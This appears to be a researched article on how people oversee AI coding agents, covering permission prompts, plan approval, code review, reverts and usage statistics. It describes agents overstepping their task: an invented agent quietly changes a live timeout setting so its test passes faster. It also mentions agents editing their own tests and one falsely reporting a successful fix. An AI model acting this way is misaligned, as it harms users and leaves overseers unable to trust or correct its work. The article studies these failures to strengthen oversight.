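# Human oversight of AI code-generating systems: where review and intervention concentrate

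## At what points can a person oversee code written by AI?

Human oversight of AI-written code covers what people do to direct, check, stop and repair the work of AI systems that produce software. Much of this oversight predates AI, since software teams have long read one another's code before using it, run automatic checks on it and kept someone on call in case it fails. AI-written code now goes through the same routines and some newer ones, such as a prompt shown to an engineer before an AI system deletes a file. The routines that apply to a particular piece of code depend on the tool that wrote it and the organisation's rules.

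### Code generators and coding agents

A code generator is an AI system that produces code or configuration. Configuration means the files and settings that control how an organisation builds, deploys and runs its software. They specify, for example, how long a program waits for a reply, which servers it runs on and who may read its data. A wrong setting can do as much damage as a wrong line of code, and it is often only a few characters long.

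The simplest code generators are autocomplete tools, which suggest the rest of a line while a programmer types. Chatbots can produce longer pieces. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff had chatbots write short snippets, then copied them into text editors. With either tool, a person has to accept or paste each piece of code before it enters the program, but can do so without reading it.

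A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, also reads files and runs commands, and it can take many steps on one instruction before it stops and the user replies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, divides the decisions in a session into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). A person can control the planning and leave nearly all the execution to the agent.

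Some agents write code without anyone guiding them as they work. Meta uses one, RACER, for routine jobs such as deleting code that no longer does anything. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says that RACER follows "runbooks", which are prompts that engineers prepare in advance for one type of job. RACER picks up a task, makes the edits in an isolated environment, runs its checks and submits the result for review. The runbook's author gives instructions once for all the edits that follow from it, and nobody has another chance to intervene until the work is finished.

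AI now writes most new code at the leading companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported in October. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures labour instead of code, and reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. These figures do not show how much of the code a person has read.

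### How an edit becomes part of a live system

Programmers rarely edit a running system directly. Instead, they propose a change, which is a set of edits to the codebase, the files a team shares. GitHub, a code-hosting site, calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. A change shows the old lines beside the new ones and includes a description of its purpose.

Automated tests, which are small programs, then run the code and compare what it does with what someone expected it to do. They are fast and can be repeated as often as needed, but they cover only the cases that a person or an agent thought to write down.

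In review, a person or another AI system examines a change before it enters the shared codebase. Adams and colleagues describe the usual process at Meta, where the author submits the change with a plan for testing it and asks one or more colleagues to review it. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises, until the reviewers accept the change or the author abandons it. Adding a change to the shared codebase is called "merging" it (Meta says "landing").

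Deployment puts the merged code onto the machines that serve users. Careful organisations deploy in stages, beginning with a small "canary" release whose failure would affect few people. Engineers watch logs and other measurements as the release widens, and if something looks wrong they can revert (undo) the merged change. A failure in a live system that harms its users or operator is called a production incident.

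### A retry limit for a payment service

An invented example shows where people fit into this sequence. An online shop runs a payment service, a program that asks a customer's bank to charge a card. If the bank doesn't answer, the service resends the request every thirty seconds, with no limit on the number of attempts. When a bank's systems go down, the useless requests pile up. An engineer decides to have a coding agent fix this.

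The engineer starts by instructing the agent to make the service give up after three attempts and mark the payment as failed. Mistakes are easiest to prevent at this point because no code exists yet. It also matters that the instruction does not prohibit changes to other settings or specify what should happen if the bank has already taken the money when the service gives up.

The agent reads the service's files and proposes to add a counter to the function that sends charges, store the limit in the configuration file so that staff can adjust it later, and write a test in which a simulated bank never replies. In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects such a plan before the work starts. The engineer could reject this one or ask for a different design, but the plan is sensible and the engineer accepts it.

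Partway through, the agent needs to run the tests, and a permission prompt appears, which is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. The engineer can allow or refuse the command. Many tools also let the engineer allow all commands of that type from then on, without further prompts. Because the request to run tests is plainly harmless, the engineer chooses this option.

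The test takes a minute and a half because the simulated bank doesn't respond to any of three attempts, each of which waits thirty seconds. To speed it up, the agent opens the configuration file and cuts the waiting time from thirty seconds to two. The test now passes in six seconds, but the live service reads the same file. An engineer watching the agent's output could interrupt at this point and tell the agent to put the setting back. However, the engineer would have to be watching during the right few seconds of a long session, and this one misses the change because they are answering email.

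When the agent reports that it has finished, the engineer can edit the code by hand. The engineer can also push back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the work fails. Restoring the old waiting time would take a few keystrokes, but the engineer would first have to notice that it had changed.

Code review lets a person inspect a finished change before anyone uses it. For example, an engineer might submit about forty lines of code, a test and two altered lines of configuration, one of which nobody asked for. Even if all the tests pass, the colleague reviewing the change can ask about the unrequested line, request a revision or approve. The reviewer can spend an hour on that line if it seems worth the time, whereas someone supervising a running process seldom can.

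A reviewer can veto a merge, and a change usually waits until somebody approves it. At Meta, however, some changes from automated sources merge without approval once they have passed a series of automated checks and a set delay has elapsed. Adams and colleagues note that a person can still reject the change during the delay. Meta also lets some changes by human authors merge at once, with a colleague reviewing them afterwards. A colleague who finds a fault at that point cannot veto the merge and has to undo the change or write another to fix it.

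In the invented case, the colleague approves the change, and the shop merges it and deploys it to one payment in a hundred. Most banks answer within a second, but a few take five. The service now stops waiting after two seconds and retries twice, and the slow banks treat each request as a new purchase. Their customers are charged three times for an order that the shop has marked as unpaid. Somebody watching the rate of failed payments could halt the release at this point, but the rate has barely moved, so the shop releases the change to everyone and has a production incident by the afternoon.

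The engineer on call reverts the change. This restores the thirty-second wait but also brings back the endless retries, because a revert removes the good lines along with the bad one. The engineer could instead have written a new change that corrected only the faulty setting, but the fault would have stayed live for longer while they worked out which setting it was.

Neither course returns any money. The duplicate charges and cancelled orders are outside the code change, so undoing it does not reverse them. Repairing the live system means finding every duplicate charge, comparing the shop's records with the banks', refunding the customers and deciding what to do about orders that the shop cancelled after taking payment three times.

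### Looking, stopping and changing

The engineer and the colleague had many chances to act, in different ways. Reviewing means looking at the work, and correcting means changing the result. Overriding means stopping or refusing something, as when a person rejects a plan or vetoes a merge. Setting the task is separate from all three because it happens before there is anything to look at, stop or change.

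| Point of oversight | Kind of act | What it typically leaves in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Direction | The text of the instruction |
| Approve the plan | Review, if the person reads it; override, if the person rejects it | A yes or a no |
| Answer a permission prompt | Override, if the answer is no | The answer; no human answer once approval is automatic |
| Interrupt the agent | Override | A stop in the session log |
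| Edit the code | Correction | New lines, often mixed in with the agent's own |
| Review the change | Review | Comments and a verdict, if there are any |
| Veto the merge | Override | A rejection |
| Revert | Override, after the event | A second change that undoes the first |
| Repair the live system | Correction | Further changes, refunds, an incident report |

A count of one kind of oversight act is not a reliable measure of the others. Suppose a team merges a hundred agent-written changes in a week and records a hundred approvals, no rejections and two reverts. The team may have carefully read all hundred changes, only two, or none. The absence of rejections is equally consistent with an agent that writes excellent code and with reviewers who click "approve" on everything.

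Corrections can happen without any override. If the engineer had spotted the two-second setting and fixed it before submitting, the colleague would have approved the change at the first attempt, and the review record would not show that a person had prevented an incident. People can also override a change without examining it closely. An engineer on call during an outage may revert the most recent change on suspicion and find out afterwards whether it caused the outage, and a reviewer may reject a three-thousand-line change solely because of its length.

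Looking is the hardest of these acts to count because it need not produce anything. Studies of code review at Meta use data from the company's review tool, Phabricator. According to Adams and colleagues, it tracks descriptive details of each change, the actions of authors and reviewers, the times of the main events and the change's current state. A colleague who reads a change for twenty minutes, finds nothing wrong and closes the window has taken none of the tracked actions, so the reading is recorded, at most, as part of the gap between two timestamps. The paper's measure of review time doesn't isolate the reading either, because it combines the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer with the time it spends under review.

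Merging after a delay makes the same difficulty worse. If nobody objects before the delay ends, the record is the same whether engineers reviewed the change and accepted it or never looked at it. An approval does leave a record, but an engineer can approve code without reading it. Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-written code therefore shows that a person signed off, but not how closely that person read the code.

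Records also cover different periods of the work. A session transcript can show plan approvals, interruptions and pushback, but it stops when the session does. A review tool's record starts when someone submits a change, which already includes any corrections the author made. Anthropic acknowledges that in its study of coding sessions, it cannot tell whether people went on to use the code or discarded it. If an engineer overrides the agent by deleting all its work the next morning, the transcript still shows a finished job.

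## How does checking an artefact differ from supervising a running process?

Most research on how people oversee automation concerns process control, in which a machine continuously operates something in real time, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. A code change, by contrast, is an artefact, or finished product. Findings from cockpits and control rooms may apply to code review, but only where the same causes are present.

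### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators rather than remove them.

The trouble starts when designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators often have little support for doing them. Losing the easy tasks can also make the difficult ones harder, because routine work keeps operators in practice and aware of what the plant is doing.

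Operators must watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought the watching was nearly impossible. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so operators cannot check its decisions as fast as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

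Taking over is no easier. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the oscillations come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators learn how the plant behaves by acting and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

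Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do this and must act on very little information. A process that needs someone to intervene has usually gone wrong in an unusual way, so handling it takes more skill than normal operation, yet the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

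How much a person can help depends on how much time they have. When a failure unfolds within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. When the process can safely run for several more minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. The system can shut itself down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft has to stay in the air while somebody deals with the fault. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and code reviewers can often work without that pressure.

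### Out of the loop

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" when people perform badly because automation has removed them from direct control. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences: operators miss changes that call for action, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing (a loss of "situation awareness"), and lose the skill to run it by hand. These effects are worse when the system fails than when it runs normally.

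In one example, an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power, but the autopilot compensated, so the crew didn't notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide failures in this way, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Kaber and Endsley also count as out of the loop anyone whose task is to accept or reject a computer's actions, which would include a code reviewer. In their experiment, thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten different divisions of labour between person and computer. The students eliminated more boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their decisions than when it also helped to devise a strategy. This favours having an engineer decide on an approach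 and an agent execute it. However, the boxes kept moving whether or not a student was ready, whereas a code change can wait until the reviewer is ready.

### From producing to evaluating

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reassessed Bainbridge's argument across three domains in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012). Endsley extended it to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), adding that people have trouble understanding AI systems and seeing their limits. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applied it to user interface design.

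*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that programmers using these tools move from producing work to evaluating it. Programmers using Copilot, GitHub's AI autocomplete tool, compared the work to proofreading. In one experiment that the paper reviews, people using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Bainbridge had cited a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The paper also found that the easy parts of programming were getting easier and the hard parts harder. Copilot handled small, well-defined pieces of code well, which left the programmer to work out how to divide up the problem. These studies tested tools much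 weaker than current agents, so their productivity results are out of date, but the question of what work remains for the person is still relevant.

Some writers carry Bainbridge's argument over to AI almost unchanged. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her points one by one to people overseeing AI agents, including the half-hour limit on vigilance. That limit is doubtful for code review, because the vigilance experiments asked people to watch a display for something rare, whereas a reviewer opens a finished change and can close it when tired.

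Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents wears away the abilities needed to supervise them. They also argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and so must supervise it as it runs. Yet in response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they say that evaluating a returned document is far less demanding than tracking a plan as it unfolds. One of their remedies is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one set of edits. Both points suggest that reviewing artefacts avoids part of the problem.

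It is less clear whether people have moved from producing to evaluating. Simkute and colleagues call the shift relative, since writing a prompt is still a form of production. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents and found that they did a good deal before the agent started. Some listed things it must never delete. Many drafted plans with it, and one wrote the core of the code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. They rarely watched the agent at work and talked most about reviewing afterwards, when they often relied on the plan or on passing tests instead of reading the code.

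The claim is therefore right about who types the code, but it leaves out the work of directing the system and overstates how much of the evaluation concerns the code itself. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up, fits better. In Sheridan's account, the person's work shifts to before and after the automated execution.

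The interviews are weak evidence on their own. They took place in the summer of 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People may direct less as agents take on longer work and draft more of the plans. Session records could settle whether people have become evaluators. That claim gains support if people's share of planning decisions falls towards their small share of execution, and fails if they keep making most of the planning decisions.

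### One wrong value in three settings

A wrong number entered into an autopilot takes effect at once. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg among accidents involving automation, and gives as a possible cause that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet per minute. From 3,000 feet above the ground, an aircraft would take nearly three and a half minutes to come down on the intended path and less than one minute on the mistaken one. In that time, the crew would have to notice, understand and correct the error while also flying an approach.

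In the hypothetical payment service, the agent cut the time the service waits for the bank from thirty seconds to two. The change has no effect while it awaits review, so the reviewer can run the service against a simulated bank that answers after five seconds, count the charges, and reject the change without affecting the shop's customers.

Suppose instead that the agent runs a command that sets the value directly in the live system. The next payment uses the new value. Within minutes a slow bank may charge a customer three times, and no reviewer will receive a change to read. A permission prompt, if the tool shows one, is the only chance to stop the command before it runs.

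| Property | Descent rate in an autopilot | Waiting time in a change under review | Waiting time set by a live command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Less than a minute | Hours or days | None, unless a prompt holds the command |
| Inspection and testing before use | The crew can read the value but cannot try it out | The reviewer can read it and run it | A person can read the command, if a prompt shows it |
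| Alarm | Cockpit warnings, if the aircraft has them | A failing test, if someone wrote the right one | Whatever monitors the live service |
| How long the fault lies dormant | Seconds | Until a slow bank meets the deployed code | Until the next slow payment |
| Undoing it | Possible while there is height left | Reject the change | Reset the value; the charges remain |
| Form of supervision | Continuous | One item | One prompt, or continuous watching |

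A coding agent can both produce an artefact and act as a running process in a single session. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes agents that call debuggers, compilers and search engines while they work on code. Engineers can review the code before it is used, but commands take effect as soon as the agent runs them. Many commands are harmless because they only read files or run in an isolated copy of the system that the engineer can discard. Supervising a command that reaches live data is closer to process control. It is worse in one respect, because pilots are at the controls when an autopilot goes wrong, whereas the engineer may not be watching the agent. Bainbridge's effects should therefore be about as strong for these commands as they are in process control, even in a team that carefully reviews every change.

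### What should weaken, persist or grow

A change awaiting review has no built-in deadline, although a queue of other changes may create one. The reviewer can read the surrounding code, ask the author a question and come back the next day. The difficulty of taking over with minimal information should therefore weaken more than any other effect. Skill loss should persist, because extra time helps only a reviewer who knows enough to suspect a problem.

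Reviewers may catch more faults when they have more time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a planted fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed such a fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a fault itself takes time, so this difference does not show that they would have fixed more faults with more time. An experiment that varied the time allowed could test this.

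A reviewer can test code by running it, whereas a pilot in the middle of an approach cannot try out the descent on a spare aircraft. Bainbridge's objection that a person cannot keep up with the computer's decisions should be weaker here, because the reviewer needs to know only what the code does, not how the agent arrived at it. Someone still has to think of the right test. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should then be zero. Across 71 tasks with hidden faults, participants made some check of their own in 65, produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35, and fixed it in 28.

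Agents may also modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out, in which case a pass can mean very little. Being able to test the artefact should mainly help reviewers who test a particular requirement. This expectation is wrong if reviewers who only rerun the existing tests catch just as many faults.

A control-room alarm sounds when a reading leaves its normal range. The nearest equivalent in code review is a failing test, but many faults don't cause a test to fail. The two-second setting even made a test pass sooner. Bainbridge's problem, that an alarm can fail without anyone noticing, should therefore be worse in code review. The problem has also occurred in aviation, as when a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987. The crew had relied on a warning system that did not work and failed to check for themselves that the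 flaps were set for take-off.

Reviewers will probably miss far more unflagged faults than flagged ones, but this prediction is wrong if they catch both about equally often. A failed check may also make reviewers more attentive for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 in 11 comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at most.

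A fault in a running process tends to show up in its readings fairly soon, unless the automation is compensating for it. Bainbridge described how such compensation can hide a fault, and code should hide faults for longer. A fault in code can go unnoticed for months, for example until a customer uses the one bank that responds slowly. By then, the people who approved the change may have forgotten it or left, and whoever repairs it has to learn the code first. Reviewers also seldom find out which of their approvals were mistakes, so they miss the feedback that people use to build knowledge, according to Bainbridge. Records that link production incidents to the changes that caused them can be used to test how much this delay matters. If most faults appear during the first small release, it matters less than it seems to.

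The operators Bainbridge described sometimes had to stabilise a process that they could not stop. A reviewer can refuse a code change, and an engineer on call can often revert one and look for the cause later, while the earlier version runs. This should weaken the irony that people have to step in at the hardest moment, because the urgent step is simple. The irony should persist where a fault has already had effects outside the software, as with the duplicate charges, or where later changes depend on the faulty one. The share of incidents that a revert alone resolves would measure how much has been gained. If that share is low, software teams still face something like a manual take-over.

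A running process needs constant attention, while a code change is a single item that a reviewer can finish checking and decide on. The half-hour limit on vigilance should therefore matter less. Automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system because it usually works, should persist, since a long run of good changes builds trust just as a long run of normal readings does. Items can also arrive so often that checking them becomes continuous work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who answer one permission prompt after another, and clicking "allow" without reading is much like filling in a log without noticing the numbers.

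Review data could be used to distinguish lapses in vigilance from complacency. If people miss more faults the longer a sitting lasts, even when earlier items were full of mistakes, then the vigilance problem seen in supervising processes also affects checking artefacts. If misses rise only after a run of good items, complacency is the better explanation, and shorter sittings will not fix it.

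## When do people step in while an agent is working?

People direct coding agents during a session as well as evaluating what they produce. Anthropic's June 2026 study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, leaving the rest to the agent.

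### How the decisions divide

A language model produced these figures by reading each transcript, listing the meaningful decisions, classifying each as planning or execution, and attributing it to the user or to Claude. In the invented payment example, the limit of three attempts would count as the engineer's planning decision, and the shorter waiting time as the agent's execution decision.

The shares count all decisions equally, although one small execution decision, like the shorter waiting time, can cause a production incident. It is also unclear who made a decision when an agent proposes something and the user agrees. If the model counts plans that users only accepted as their own, the 70% figure overstates how much they direct. The figure is an average over seven months, so it can't show whether people hand over more of the planning as agents improve.

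In a typical session, the user typed about four prompts, and the agent responded to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

An agent may work for a long stretch even when its user is paying attention. Prompts from users the model rated as experts in the task led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. However, much of that gap reflects differences in the work. Once the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only about 9% to the number of actions.

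Stepping in during a session also matters more for some kinds of work than others. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and changing its configuration, grew from 14% to 21%. If a command in one of these sessions reaches a live system, a later review can't stop it.

### Plans and permission prompts

People reject plans far more often than single actions. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of permission prompts.

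The higher rejection rate for plans does not by itself show that users read them more carefully than permission prompts. A plan bundles many choices, and a user may reject all of it because they dislike one. If each choice had the same 3% chance of meeting an objection as a permission prompt, a plan with sixteen independent choices would have a 39% chance of rejection (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, and the user may only want a revision. Most permission prompts probably concern harmless commands, so their low rejection rate, like a low rejection rate in code review, does not show how carefully users read them.

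The 3% figure also covers only the prompts that users still saw. Claude Code lets users write standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

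Other users turned the prompts off more directly. About 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Many of the agent's actions therefore never reached a person for a decision, so the 3% can't be converted into a share of all its actions.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts did little. Since 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose another default. An AI classifier then checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.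 Most of the other ways to object in auto mode depend on the user noticing something without being asked.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions can both rise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

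The people who trust the agent most also stop it most. Anthropic favours the explanation that they have changed how they oversee it. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. A user with auto-approval on gets no prompt, so they have to interrupt the agent while it is running.

This change need not mean that users object more often overall. If a user sees three permission prompts in a turn and refuses each with a probability of 3%, the chance of refusing at least one is about 9%, the same as the experienced users' interruption rate. With ten prompts, the chance is 26%. Switching to auto-approval could therefore leave the number of objections unchanged or cut it by two-thirds, depending on how many prompts the user saw before. The timing also changes, since a refusal comes before the action and an interruption often comes after it has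 begun.

Anthropic offers other possible reasons for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time of the study, Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default, so new users began with that method whether or not they preferred it. Another weakness of the comparison is that people who disliked the tool will mostly have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the two groups differ in more than experience.

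Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how low the rate remains, since even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. The reasons for interrupting partly support Anthropic's reading, but people can stop an agent for several of them without having examined its work. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

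Most turns also leave little time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen that long in case something goes wrong.

### Pushback after a turn

People much more often let the agent finish and then object than interrupt it while it is working. The best public evidence is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected session logs from open-source developers. The version with data up to September 2026 contains almost 18,000 sessions, more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, from 589 users and 707 code repositories. The developers had all installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish their logs. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes Entire.

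Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, as when one user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work without giving a specific fix. In a failure report, the user says the result is broken. For example, an agent announced a successful repair, and the user replied with a screenshot showing the fault was still there.

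Users made these three kinds of pushback in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, so they objected in about half of all turns. The pushback rate hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote. Even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept, users continued to direct it, pushing back about as often as in other sessions.

The 45.7% pushback rate is approximate because a language model classified the prompts. On 100 prompts that people had labelled, the model correctly judged whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. If all its errors had been false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if they had all been misses, about 67%. The definition is also broad enough to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Pushback therefore measures how often people redirect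 an agent, not only how often they catch an error. The interruption rate is more reliable because the logs record each interruption explicitly.

In SWE-chat, handing over a finished plan made up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the sessions. If it also accounts for 69% of the prompts, users interrupted about 7,100 of its turns, about 1,040 of them when it handed over a plan. The agents handed over 2,966 plans in total, so by this rough estimate, users stopped about 35% of them, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 39% for rejected plans. Rejecting a plan and interrupting at one may well be the same act. Either way, two separate datasets suggest that people step in most readily just before an agent starts writing code.

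What happens to the code afterward also indicates how much people intervene. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits line by line and found that only 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in a commit, the unit in which programmers save edits to a codebase. Users deleted 29.8%, and agents overwrote another 8.1%, typically because the user had pushed back. Users rewrote less than 3% by hand, so when these developers disliked code, they usually removed it or told the agent to redo it.

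The true survival rate may be lower, since logs don't enter the dataset when a user abandons all of an agent's work. The researchers could also clearly match code to sessions in only 48% of cases. The survival rate was 44.3% in the April version of the dataset. Better agents could explain the rise since then, but the dataset also more than tripled in size and included a smaller share of Claude Code sessions. A high survival rate doesn't prove that the code is good. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 65.0% of the code survived, which could mean that the code was better or users examined it less.

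### How often the agent asks

An agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask a question. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

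In the SWE-chat data, by contrast, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how they divided the coding with it. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. Definitions may explain some of the difference between these results and Anthropic's. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification question is one that Claude Code asks through a special tool with a menu of options, so a question in ordinary text at the end of a reply may not count. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is wider and includes waiting for test results or a password.

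On either measure, a question helps only when the agent detects something to ask about. In the payment example it detected nothing.

### Interruptions in a four-turn session

A rough calculation shows how rare interruptions are. The expected number in a session is the number of turns multiplied by the interruption rate. For a new user with a rate of 5%, four turns give 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 interruptions, or one every five sessions on average. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a session is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

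| User | Interruptions per turn | Expected in four turns | Chance of at least one | Agent actions per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Claude Code user | 5% | 0.20 | 19% | 200 |
| Experienced Claude Code user | 9% | 0.36 | 31% | about 110 |
| SWE-chat developer | 4.5% | 0.18 | 17% | about 220 |

The last column assumes ten actions per turn for everyone. Turns are probably not independent, because users are likely to interrupt several times in a session that goes badly. Such clustering would leave the expected number of interruptions unchanged, but fewer sessions would have any. Most four-turn sessions therefore run without an interruption, even for experienced users.

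In a four-turn session, a user has three chances to push back, because at the first prompt there is no earlier work to object to. At the rate in SWE-chat, adjusted to exclude first prompts, the user would push back about one and a half times. But SWE-chat sessions are much longer, averaging about thirteen prompts, and people may object less in short sessions because the tasks are easier.

### What Google's 88% counts

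Nearly all of these rates describe Claude Code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran two of the studies, and the SWE-chat rates for interruptions, pushback and questions come only from Claude Code sessions. Users of other agents may behave differently, particularly if those agents ask for approval at different points.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that by September 2026 AI was the main author of 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge a change were "fully autonomous", meaning that people had given the AI fewer than three rounds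 of instruction. Google's figure is the remaining 88.1%.

If both percentages cover the same changes, at least 79% of all changes were mainly AI-written but not autonomous (91.3 − 11.9 = 79.4). This fits Anthropic's data, in which people direct the work and the agent carries it out. The 88% of changes that were not autonomous can't be read as a rate of corrections, because that group would include a change where the developer typed "continue" three times as well as one where the developer rewrote half of it. The typical Claude Code session has four prompts, so it would also fall outside Google's definition of autonomous, even if the user never objected to anything.

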